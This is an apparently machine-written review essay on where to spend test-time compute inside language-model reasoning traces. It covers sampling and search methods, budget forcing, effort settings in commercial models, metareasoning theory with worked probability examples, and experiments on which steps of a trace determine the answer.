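# Where to Spend Test-Time Compute Within a Reasoning Trace

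## Reasoning traces, per-query budgets and the ways of spending more compute

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, often thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Researchers call the computation used to answer a question "test-time compute", to distinguish it from the computation used in training. More test-time compute can raise accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions, but it takes more time, memory and money. Early researchers mostly studied how much compute to give each question. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* that the central question has since become where to spend it.

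### How a model builds a trace

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to different texts on different runs. The reasoning trace is everything the model generates between receiving the question and giving its final answer.

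Suppose a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives 5 pens to each of 16 pupils, and a model is asked how many pens remain. A good trace might have three short paragraphs: 7 × 12 = 84 pens bought; 16 × 5 = 80 pens handed out; 84 − 80 = 4 pens left. Yang and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, split traces at blank lines, so each paragraph counts as one step. This rule is crude because a paragraph may contain several inferences or none.

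A prefix is the part of a trace up to some point, and a model can continue generating from there. After the first two paragraphs of the trace above, only the subtraction remains. If the second paragraph instead contains 16 × 5 = 70, the prefix has an error and the likely answer is 14.

The key-value (KV) cache reduces the compute needed to continue from a prefix. As the model processes each token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses again for every later token. The cache stores them so the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Generating several continuations from one prefix is called branching, and the continuations can share the prefix's stored results. If each step of the pen trace takes 20 tokens, eight separate traces require 480 tokens, while eight continuations from the end of the second step require 40 + 8 × 20 = 200. Sharing the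 cache also halved memory use when Yang and colleagues branched 64 continuations from one prefix of a competition problem. Branching later saves more, but it also makes the continuations depend on more of the earlier reasoning. For example, if the shared prefix contains 70, all eight continuations subtract 70.

### Ways to spend more on one question

The per-query budget is the total computation allowed for one question, which researchers count in tokens, samples, arithmetic operations or seconds. The simplest way to use a bigger budget is to generate a longer trace. After reaching 14, the model may continue, redo the multiplication and get 4. It may also recheck the line that was already correct, or repeat itself.

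Self-consistency uses the budget to generate several complete traces and returns the most common answer. If five traces of the pen problem end in 4, 14, 4, 4 and 24, it returns 4. The method needs no judge, but voting can only reinforce answers the model already tends to produce. If there are two possible answers and each trace has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over three traces is right 64.8% of the time. If each trace has a 40% chance, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than sampling once.

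Best-of-N also samples N complete traces, and returns the one with the highest score from a scoring model. One correct trace is enough if the scorer rates it highest. If each trace has a 20% chance of being right, eight traces include at least one right answer about 83% of the time, though a vote among them could easily pick a wrong answer.

Self-consistency and best-of-N both use uniform allocation, which means every trace is treated the same and runs to its end, including the one that went wrong at 16 × 5. Search over partial traces is meant to avoid that waste. It usually uses a process reward model (PRM), a separately trained model that scores individual reasoning steps, whereas an outcome reward model scores only finished solutions. In beam search, a common version, the system generates several candidates for the next step, keeps those with the highest PRM scores, prunes the rest (ends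 them before they reach an answer) and repeats. For the pen problem, a good PRM would rate "16 × 5 = 80" above "16 × 5 = 70", and the system would use its remaining tokens on branches from the first. This is adaptive allocation, because the system changes how it divides the budget during the run, based on the reasoning so far. PRMs make mistakes, and a search can end up exploiting them. Some methods don't use a PRM and instead branch where the model is uncertain about the next token.

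### Choosing a strategy by difficulty

None of these methods is best for every question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, which first appeared in 2024, tried to find out which one suits which question. They framed the choice as an optimisation. Given a question q and a budget N, pick the settings θ (the search method, say, or the split between parallel and sequential attempts) that make a correct answer most likely:

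θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of P(correct answer | q, θ, N)

Nobody can evaluate this directly for a question whose answer is unknown, so Snell and colleagues used difficulty as a proxy. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 questions from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions by success rate into five difficulty levels. For each level, they then used the strategy that had done best on held-out questions of the same difficulty. Calculating a success rate requires the answer key, so a second version of the method used the average PRM score on the same samples instead.

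The best strategy did depend on difficulty. On the two easiest levels beam search got worse as the budget grew, probably because it was exploiting flaws in the PRM. On the next two it beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level nothing made meaningful progress. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to revise its own answers in sequence. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went on revisions, and harder ones did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. (Revision had its own hazard: it turned around 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones, so a vote or a scorer still had to choose among the versions.)

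The main result is a gain in efficiency over best-of-N, which the abstract gives as "more than 4×" and the body as "up to 4×". The body's wording is more reliable. With revisions, the difficulty-based strategy beat best-of-N using 64 samples, compared with 256 for best-of-N. With search, it "nearly" beat best-of-N using 16 samples, compared with 64, but part of that advantage faded at larger budgets when the PRM estimated the difficulty.

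A fair test of such a claim is a compute-matched comparison, which allows each method the same total compute. Snell and colleagues counted each method's calls to the scorer but left out the 2,048 samples used to estimate difficulty, 32 times the 64 samples the chosen strategy then used. They acknowledge the omission, and they wanted to find out what good allocation could achieve. The paper therefore gives solid evidence that the right strategy varies with difficulty, but much weaker evidence that anyone running such a system would have used three quarters less compute.

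Snell and colleagues also asked whether extra test-time compute could replace a bigger model. At equal total computation, the small model with extra test-time compute often beat a model about 14 times larger on easy and medium questions, especially when few queries were expected relative to the amount of training. On hard questions the larger model usually won. They report that two later groups reproduced the main findings with openly available Llama and Qwen models.

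### Forcing a trace to be longer or shorter

OpenAI had shown that o1's accuracy rose steadily with test-time compute, but did not publish the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get the same behaviour. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They then controlled the length of the model's traces using a method they called budget forcing. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To extend a trace, the software suppresses that marker and appends the word "Wait". In the pen example, a trace about to stop at 14 would continue from "Wait", perhaps to 80 and then 4.

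Extending the traces raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The curve flattened at six extensions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The evidence that budget forcing controls trace length is stronger. When Muennighoff and colleagues put a token limit in the prompt, the model kept to it in only 40% of test runs, because it cannot reliably count tokens. With budget forcing, it stayed within the limit every time.

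*s1: Simple test-time scaling* concluded that sequential reasoning scales better than parallel sampling, partly because 64-way voting with the original Qwen model did not match s1. But that comparison changes the model as well as the method. In a further test on s1 itself, tree search with a process reward model (PRM) overtook sequential scaling. In that test, when the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, the sequential responses to 12 of the 30 problems exceeded the model's context window (the maximum text it can handle).

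Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, analyzed the procedure and found that most of the apparent scaling came from cutting traces short. Any model appears to improve with length if the experimenter starts from severely truncated traces, and Wu got such curves from models with and without training on long traces. Appending "Wait" had a much smaller effect. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 77.8% accuracy after one and two extensions, and its answer was unchanged about 98% of the time. Two Qwen models gained two or three points. The accuracy of s1 rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model switched its answer back and forth on a single problem. Wu also used the 30 AIME problems, so these small changes call for as much caution as the original gain. Still, without some signal for when to stop, there is no reason to expect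 the last answer to be the best.

Training seems to affect how well a model uses extensions. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests up to eight extensions under a cap of 2,048 tokens. One 7-billion-parameter model, trained to make steady use of its budget, held up better than its rivals at two, four and six extensions but dipped at eight. A version trained by an older method got worse throughout. *UniT* (2026) applies the technique to image generation, where the budget is a number of rounds and the appended phrase is "Let's edit the image". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the technique as "a minimal mechanism for allocating test-time compute adaptively". "Minimal" is fair, since the extra computation always goes at the end of the trace.

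### Models that set their own budget

A fixed length limit allows easy and hard questions the same number of tokens, and Snell's difficulty estimate takes far too much compute to run on every query. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make the estimate in a single token. The first token of its response selects one of three modes: NoThink, for answering as quickly as possible; Short; or Long. During training, a correct answer earned a base reward of 1.3 in NoThink, 1.2 in Short and 1.0 in Long. The NoThink and Short rewards shrank with every token, so NoThink gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short up to about 3,000 and Long after that. NoThink responses were capped at 1,024 tokens and Short responses at 3,000, and a balancing term discouraged the model from using one mode for everything.

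On 500 held-out MATH problems, the mean response length fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On easier grade-school problems, responses were 76% shorter. An earlier two-mode version collapsed into a single mode on a number puzzle, which makes sense because the puzzle's instances were all about equally hard, so the model had no differences in difficulty to learn from. These results come from one small model, but the method removes the largest uncounted use of compute in Snell and colleagues' scheme.

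Commercial products now offer something similar. As of late 2026, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of the values. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, does not support "none". At a given setting, the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. A separate "pro" mode does more work on a request at higher cost. Developers can also cap the total output, but a request that hits the cap while the model is still reasoning may return no answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens.

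Anthropic has gone further in removing users' control over token counts. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that "adaptive thinking" is always on and that a request that sets a thinking budget in tokens returns an error. Users instead pick one of five effort levels, with "high" as the default. *Steering thinking*, which covers an earlier generation of models, says that the model skips thinking on simple tasks at "low" and always thinks at "max", with no constraint on depth. The model can also think between tool calls, for instance after reading a search result.

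Google also moved from numeric budgets to named levels. Gemini 2.5 took a budget in tokens, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced thinking levels, which Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes as "relative allowances", not strict guarantees of token use. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. Users can also cap output tokens, but the cap is a hard cutoff that does not affect how the model plans its reasoning.

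### A setting for the question and a place in the trace

All of these controls, from effort levels to Kassenaar's modes, apply to the question as a whole. Placement instead concerns how to divide a given budget among the parts of one trace, or among several partial traces. A model divides its budget in this way whenever it writes more about one step than another, and setting an effort level leaves the division to the model.

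In the pen problem, a model can use the same budget on different parts of the trace. Suppose each step again takes 20 tokens, and consider three plans that each use 200. The model could write one 60-token trace and use the other 140 tokens to recheck it. It could write the first two steps once and then make eight attempts at the subtraction. Or it could write the first step once, make eight attempts at 16 × 5, keep the best one and subtract once. If this model tends to get 16 × 5 wrong, the second plan may well produce the same wrong answer, 14, eight times. The third plan gives the model eight chances to get the multiplication right, as long as there is some way to tell that 80 is correct and 70 is not.

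## The argument that placement matters more than the size of the budget

Yang and colleagues argue for focusing on where to spend compute rather than how much to spend, because generating more independent traces brings diminishing returns. In their test on one AIME 2025 problem, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 512 complete traces, which took more than four hours and 21 million tokens. Only 34 traces reached the right answer. One wrong answer got 90 votes and another got 59, so self-consistency returned a wrong answer.

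More traces would probably not have helped, because voting selects the most common answer, which here was wrong. But at a success rate of 34 in 512, a batch of 64 traces contains at least one correct answer about 99% of the time. A perfect checker of final answers would therefore have solved the problem with a fraction of the compute and no change in placement. The example shows that adding samples to a vote can stop helping, but it doesn't show that compute would help more elsewhere.

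A second AIME problem provides better evidence for that. Yang and colleagues paused 64 traces midway, ranked them with a small scoring model that uses the reasoning model's internal activations, and generated 64 continuations from the top-ranked prefix. The continuations were correct 87.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for independent traces. On the 512-trace problem, the same procedure raised the success rate from 1.6% to 39.1%. The 512-trace run had a success rate of 6.6% without branching, so the 1.6% may partly reflect bad luck or a different model. Both problems are hard and were chosen to motivate a method, so these results show how large the effect of placement can be but give little indication of its usual size.

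Yang and colleagues then state the problem formally. A policy π decides, during the run, which partial traces to continue, branch or end. The aim is to find the policy that makes a correct final answer most likely without exceeding a hardware budget B:

maximise over π: P(final answer is correct | question, π), subject to Ω(π) ≤ B

Here Ω(π) is the policy's peak use of compute and memory. In practice, B limits how many traces can run at once and how much memory their KV caches use. This differs from a per-query token budget, because two policies can stay within the same peak limit and still generate very different total numbers of tokens.

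Yang and colleagues motivate their work with a shift from how much compute to spend to where to spend it, but they did not measure that shift. Their main experiments allow 256 traces per problem and compare ways of using them, including their own algorithm, Gambit. To show that placement now matters more than budget size, someone would have to vary both and compare the effects.

Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, had made a similar argument about a different resource, verifier calls. Choosing a strategy for each problem, as Snell and colleagues did, ignores that easy and hard decisions can occur in the same trace. Qu's system proposes several next steps, discards those that break explicit rules, ranks the rest and decides how many to send to a PRM. The objective is again to maximise accuracy, here under a limit on the expected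 number of verifier calls.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 MATH problems, the system reached 55.2% accuracy using 44.8 calls per problem on average. Beam search reached 51.8% with 64 calls. The more telling comparison is with a version of Qu's own system that made a fixed number of checks at every point: it also scored 51.8%, using 54 calls. Varying the number of checks therefore added 3.4 points, or 17 problems, and saved calls as well. That is direct evidence for placement, though from one small model and without error ranges. (The abstract puts the saving at 44%, but the reported call counts give 30%.)

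### The value of a computation

Researchers had a theory of how to choose which computations to run long before they had reasoning models. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set it out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), where "metareasoning" means reasoning about which reasoning to do. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, which Matheson applied to computation in 1968.

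The value of a computation is the improvement it should bring to a decision, minus its cost. Let b be what the reasoner believes now, c a possible computation, b′ the beliefs it might hold afterwards and U(a) the value of choosing action a. Then:

VOC(c, b) = E[max over a of E(U(a) | b′) − max over a of E(U(a) | b)] − cost(c)

The outer average is taken over the possible results of the computation. Suppose a model solving the pen problem is 60% confident in the answer 4 and 40% confident in 14, and a right answer is worth 1. Answering immediately is worth 0.6. Rechecking 16 × 5 would show which answer is right and raise that value to 1, a gain of 0.4. If we deduct 0.1 for the compute used by either check, rechecking 16 × 5 has a net value of 0.3. Rechecking 7 × 12, which is not in doubt, cannot change the answer, so its net value is −0.1.

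Russell and Wefald's rule is to perform the computation with the highest net value, then repeat until no computation has a positive value. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, written around 1990) applied the rule to the board game Othello. The program ignored any position whose value could not change the choice of move. It beat a standard search that looked six moves ahead by six games to two, while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions (76,371 versus 4,640,323). Eight games is a small sample, and counting positions leaves out the work of deciding which ones to examine. Still, the savings were large in a setting where a program could estimate the value of a computation from past games.

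The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate, because it depends on everything the reasoner might do next. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), each computation incurs a penalty, and the reward for the decision comes only when deliberation ends. A common shortcut, which appears in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), is to value each computation as if the reasoner had to decide immediately afterwards. This can undervalue computations that are useful only in combination. For example, the first half of a long check may not change the decision by itself, so a reasoner using the shortcut would give it no value and never reach the second half.

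De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the theory into a training reward. For a question x, a correct answer y and a reasoning chain z, the reward is:

R(x, y, z) = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

In this formula, π is the model's own probability, l(z) is the length of the chain in tokens and γ sets the penalty for each token. A chain scores well if it makes the correct answer much more likely without using many tokens. The model wrote four chains for each question, and De Sabbata and colleagues kept those with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains on chains leading to correct answers regardless of length. The new reward shortened output by 23% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 32% on an 8-billion-parameter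 one. Average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1% on the smaller model and from 61.9% to 63.5% on the larger.

The models also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones, so they had learned more than just to be brief. But the reward scores a whole chain, so two chains with the same length and effect get the same reward regardless of where their useful steps are. Computing the reward also requires the correct answer, which is available in training but not when a user asks a new question. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn to weigh the benefit of reasoning against its length, but not that it can identify which step should get the next token.

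### When a budget is well divided

By the same reasoning, a fixed budget should be divided so that the last unit of compute spent on each part of the trace brings the same gain. If the last unit in one part brought less than an extra unit would bring in another, moving it would improve the result. When returns diminish in every part, a division that no such move can improve is the best available.

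*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) proves this argument for samples spread across questions. If each sample answers a question correctly with probability p, then n samples include a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. After m samples, one more adds p(1 − p)^m to that probability. A division of samples is best when, for some threshold λ shared by all questions, every allocated sample added at least λ and no further sample would add more than λ.

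Suppose two questions have success rates of 0.5 and 0.2 per sample and share five samples. Successive samples raise the chance of at least one correct answer by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 on the first question, and by 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102 on the second. The best division is two samples for the first question and three for the second. Taking every sample that adds more than a fixed threshold gives the same division if the threshold is between 0.125 and 0.128. The last gains on the two questions, 0.25 and 0.128, differ because samples can't be divided.

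Questions contribute separately to a total score, but a trace usually needs all its steps to be right, so the steps' probabilities multiply. Steps should therefore be compared by the proportional gain in each one's probability. Raising one step's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the whole trace 50% more likely to be right, whatever the other steps' probabilities are.

In this example, a trace has three equally long steps that succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. The budget covers six step-samples, each a single attempt at one step. Attempts are independent, and a perfect step checker picks out a correct attempt whenever there is one. The last plan in the table instead uses the budget for two complete traces and applies a perfect checker to their final answers.

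| Plan | Calculation | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at every step | 0.75 × 0.9975 × 0.9975 | 0.746 |
| Four attempts at step one, one at each other step | 0.9375 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.846 |
| Four attempts at step three, one at each other step | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.999994 | 0.475 |
| Two whole traces with a final checker | 1 − (1 − 0.451)² | 0.699 |

The equal-gain rule gives the best plan. Each step needs one attempt, which leaves three to place. The first extra attempt at step one raises the trace's chance of being right by 50%, the next by about 17% and the third by about 7%. An extra attempt at step two would raise it by only 5%, so all three go to step one. Placing them at step three instead would add almost nothing to the 0.451 chance that a single trace is right.

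Generating two attempts at each step works better than generating two whole traces, even though both produce the same amount of text. With a step checker, the system can combine a good first step from one attempt with a good second step from another. If it checks only at the end, at least one trace must be right throughout.

These results depend heavily on the step checker. If it picks among the four attempts at random, step one still succeeds half the time and the whole trace succeeds with probability 0.451, the same as a single trace. To match two whole traces judged by a perfect final checker, the step checker must raise the chance of success at step one to 0.774, which is about 63% of the possible improvement from 0.5 to 0.9375.

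### Three conditions

The argument for placement holds only if some steps gain more from extra compute than others, the system can identify those steps in time to act, and identifying them takes little compute.

If all three steps in the example had the same chance of success, two attempts at each would be the best plan. But difficulty is only a rough guide to where extra compute helps. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide repeated attempts among questions and found that the next attempt helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty. Easy questions are probably solved already, and very hard ones will probably stay unsolved. After k attempts, the next one helps most on questions with a success rate of 1/(k + 1) per attempt.

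Bae says explicitly that this model does not describe how to spend compute inside a run. Someone dividing attempts among questions can abandon a hopeless one and lose only that question, but a trace that skips a necessary step fails. In the multiplied model, the least reliable step therefore gets the most attempts. In a real trace, there may be another route to the answer, so the best response to a hopeless step may be to return to an earlier prefix and avoid it. Qu also found that no allocation helps if the model never proposes a correct next step, because checking more candidates won't find one. This was clearest on the hardest MATH problems.

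Detection is probably the most demanding condition. Bae tested several ways of choosing which unsolved question to attempt next. On the hardest workload, using a related model's past success rates on the same questions raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no policy Bae tested did better than taking the questions in turn. The gain disappeared when the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the policy and workload. (A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.) The predictions Bae tried that took little compute, such as those based on features of the question's text, barely reached that level on the weakest models.

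Errors in checking can be just as damaging. In Bae's tests, the gain nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. If 1% of attempts are right, for example, and the verifier accepts all of those plus 5% of the rest, only about one accepted answer in six is right. Bae's experiments covered whole attempts, so the thresholds may not carry over to individual steps, but a step checker faces the same problem wherever correct continuations are rare.

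A checker must also judge early steps before the system spends compute on later ones. If it can judge step one only after reading the finished trace, it is no better for this purpose than a final checker. But early reasoning gives a scorer less to work with, and Yang and colleagues warn that early scores are noisy. In *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, Zhang (2026) raises a related problem for systems that start work before a user's input is complete: a useful branch may finish too late, and checking and repairing early work can use up the time gained by starting early.

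Detection uses compute from the same budget as the reasoning. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides the total time into three parts: solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and deciding how much planning to do. Planning can make the solving faster, but it is worth doing only up to a point. Some metareasoning can be better than none, but a reasoner can't avoid the overhead by planning perfectly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that finding the best computation at one level creates a problem at the level above that takes a lot of compute to solve.

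A formula in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the price of detection concrete. Let g run from 0, when the verifier checks only finished solutions, to 1, when it checks every step. With a total budget C, the number of candidate solutions the system can afford is:

N(g) = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁g)

C_gen is the compute needed to generate a candidate solution, c₀ is the compute for a basic check of it, and c₁ is the extra compute for checking every step. If these are 100, 20 and 60 units, a budget of 1,800 units is enough for 15 candidates with final checks or 10 with step checks. Checking every step has to improve the results at least as much as the five extra candidates would.

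In the three-step example, whether extra attempts at step one beat two whole traces depends on how much compute a check uses. Suppose each check uses as much compute as generating r steps, and both plans' budgets include their checks. Two whole traces then use as much compute as generating 6 + 2r steps. Within that budget, a system can make three checked attempts at step one and one unchecked attempt at each of the other steps only if r is 1 or less. That plan has a success rate of 0.790, compared with 0.699 for two whole traces. If r is greater than 1, only two attempts at step one fit, and the rate falls to 0.677, which is worse than writing two whole traces even with a perfect step checker.

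### Why the size of the budget still matters

No division of six step-samples in the example can do better than 0.846, while nine samples spread evenly give 0.875 and twelve give 0.937. So a careless division of a larger budget can beat the best division of a smaller one, and the total still limits the best possible result. Placement also helps, since six well-placed samples beat three whole traces, which use nine samples and succeed with probability 0.835. Qu's results with a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving as the budget grew to 128 generations per problem, even though the system was already choosing where to check. In later tests, the best achievable accuracy also rises with the budget.

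Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the most practical version of this objection in *Think Again or Think Longer?*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 4,096 tokens for a first attempt at each of 500 MATH problems, and it scored 59.0%. They then trained a controller to pick out attempts that a second, checking pass could probably repair. This raised accuracy to 76.3%, using an average of 7,104 tokens per problem. But simply raising the first attempt's limit to 8,192 tokens gave nearly the same accuracy, 76.0%, with an average of 5,124 tokens, or 28% fewer. On easier grade-school problems, the longer limit again matched the controller's accuracy with fewer tokens.

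Many of the original failures were attempts that had hit their limit, which explains much of this result. The controller was using a second pass to fix failures that a better limit would have prevented. Dip and colleagues advise developers to tune the initial budget first, then add selective checking when they need explicit checks or want to avoid changing correct answers. This is good advice, and it also applies to evaluation, since a placement method can look impressive when the baseline's budget is badly chosen. The test is less informative about placement inside a trace because the controller acts only after the first attempt has ended.

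The best place to spend compute also depends partly on how much there is. With six step-samples, the best plan puts all three extra attempts at step one. With eight, it makes four attempts at step one and two at each of the other steps, because a fifth attempt at step one would add less than a second attempt elsewhere. Similarly, Bae found that a larger budget shifts the best allocation across questions toward harder ones.

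*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which allocates compute across questions, links the size of the budget to its placement through λ, a penalty on each unit of compute. When λ is zero, every question gets the maximum amount of compute. As λ rises, the system first cuts compute where it adds least. A developer can fix the total budget and find the λ that uses it up, or fix λ and let it determine the total.

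Horvitz and Breese worked through a case in which the total thinking time follows from the penalty on each second. The quality of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), so improvement slows over time, and each second carries a penalty of c. The best time to stop is when the rate of improvement has fallen to c, at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 cuts it to 2.23 seconds, a reduction of about three quarters.

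*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han et al., 2026) applies this view to reasoning traces. Further reasoning is worthwhile only while its expected benefit outweighs the compute it uses, and that balance changes as the trace develops. A problem may need a lot of work at first and almost none once the model has found a promising route. A system that followed this rule would not need a separate budget, because its decisions to continue would determine the length of the trace.

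## Which steps of a trace decide the answer

Researchers have used two methods to find the steps that most affect the answer. Some sample many complete traces and look for features that correlate with correct answers. Others change, cut or regenerate part of a trace and measure how the answer changes. These interventions give stronger evidence, because a hard question can produce both a poor opening and a wrong answer even if the opening did not cause the error.

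### The first step and the final answer

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argued that the first step has the most influence. They sampled 64 traces for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They started a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, rather than at blank lines. "Wait" was too common to use as a marker, and "Let me verify" was too rare. They then cut each trace after its first step, made the model answer immediately and compared that answer with the one from the full trace.

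Liao and colleagues excluded questions that a model always or never solved, leaving 38 for the distilled model. On those, final accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when the first step led to a wrong answer. The gap was 43 points on questions with a success rate of up to 33%, and 33 points on those above 67%. The correlation between a correct first answer and a correct final answer was 0.60. The Qwen3 model showed the same pattern.

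Question difficulty alone could produce a correlation this high. Suppose a model's first and final answers are each right 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and are independent within each question. If we pool equal numbers of traces from the two questions, final accuracy is 82% after a right first answer and 18% after a wrong one, a correlation of 0.64. Grouping the questions by difficulty limits this effect. In the hardest group, no question had a success rate above 33%, so mixing questions could create a gap of at most 33 points. The actual gap was 43 points, so the first step must carry some information beyond the question's difficulty.

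It is less clear what that information is, because a step that ends at "Alternatively" can be very long. In a later benchmark of faulty first steps by Liao and colleagues, the steps averaged 1,355 tokens and the longest was 3,928. A step that long may contain a whole attempt at the problem. If a trace never contains "Alternatively", its first step is the entire trace, and the two answers should nearly always agree. A wrong first answer also doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error, since it may not have finished its calculation.

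### Changing the opening

Liao and colleagues tested for a causal effect by putting an error in the first step of a trace. They took a model's final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the remaining result by 1 or 10. In their example, the last line adds 100 and 13 and gets 103 instead of 113. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. Changing the number cut accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% in the distilled model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the Qwen3 model.

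These models often accept a wrong number even when the context contains the working that would correct it. But Liao and colleagues did not make the same change later in a trace, so their experiment can't show that the beginning is the most vulnerable place. They also inserted a finished solution, and traces don't normally begin with one.

Their benchmark, LaBoR, is closer to normal use. It has 53 competition problems, each with a faulty first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which neither of two test models recovered. Even so, most of the eight models they evaluated lost only 3.7 to 11.4 points, or about two to six problems, compared with starting from the question alone. The largest, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, lost nothing. The best model solved only 47.2% of the problems, so there was less accuracy to lose than in the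 first experiment. Still, a faulty first step written by a model seems to do much less damage than a false result in a finished solution.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) compared positions within a trace by disrupting traces at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their length. The seven kinds of disruption included random characters, a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated problem. After each disruption, they deleted the rest of the trace and had the same model write eight continuations. The nine models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, usually recovered. In most conditions, the majority of continuations were correct for nearly every problem. Earlier disruptions did more harm, and larger models recovered more reliably.

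That is direct evidence that position matters, but the test favoured recovery because it used only problems that every model had already solved. A later disruption also leaves the model more correct reasoning to work from, and at 90% of a correct trace, the prefix may already contain the answer. Early disruption may therefore be harmful because so little correct work came before it.

Reasoning traces also repeat information, which makes it easier for models to recover from a single error. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that alter one step and leave the others intact. Even when the altered step was important, the models could recover the correct answer from the rest.

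Some early choices affect the length of a trace much more than its answer. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the first token of a trace and kept the next 199 tokens fixed. On grade-school mathematics problems, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

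### Spending compute on the opening

If openings predict answers, a system can save compute by abandoning the poor ones. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings for each question, scored them with a PRM, completed only the best 16 and took a majority vote. For this test, they made every opening 512 tokens long instead of using the "Alternatively" rule, because the word might appear late or never. Across four models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, this method used 28–29% of the tokens needed for 64 complete traces. Each model's average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.1 points.

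Most of the token saving comes from completing fewer traces. Sixteen traces use about a quarter of the tokens of 64, and the 48 discarded openings add about 25,000 more. Any 16 traces might have been enough for a good vote, so the saving alone doesn't show that selection kept accuracy up. In a test on competition problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, Liao and colleagues found that selection consistently beat ordinary sampling when openings were longer than 512 tokens. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning for the PRM to score well. Selection does seem to help, but the 70% figure also includes whatever an ordinary vote could have saved by using fewer traces.

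Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, tested early placement more directly. Their system generates several candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty, a measure of how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. For a step of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is:

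C = −(1 / nV) · Σ over positions i and tokens j of log(V · p(j at position i))

C is zero when the model assigns every token the same probability, and it rises as the probabilities become more concentrated. Steps again end at blank lines, and the system requires no PRM.

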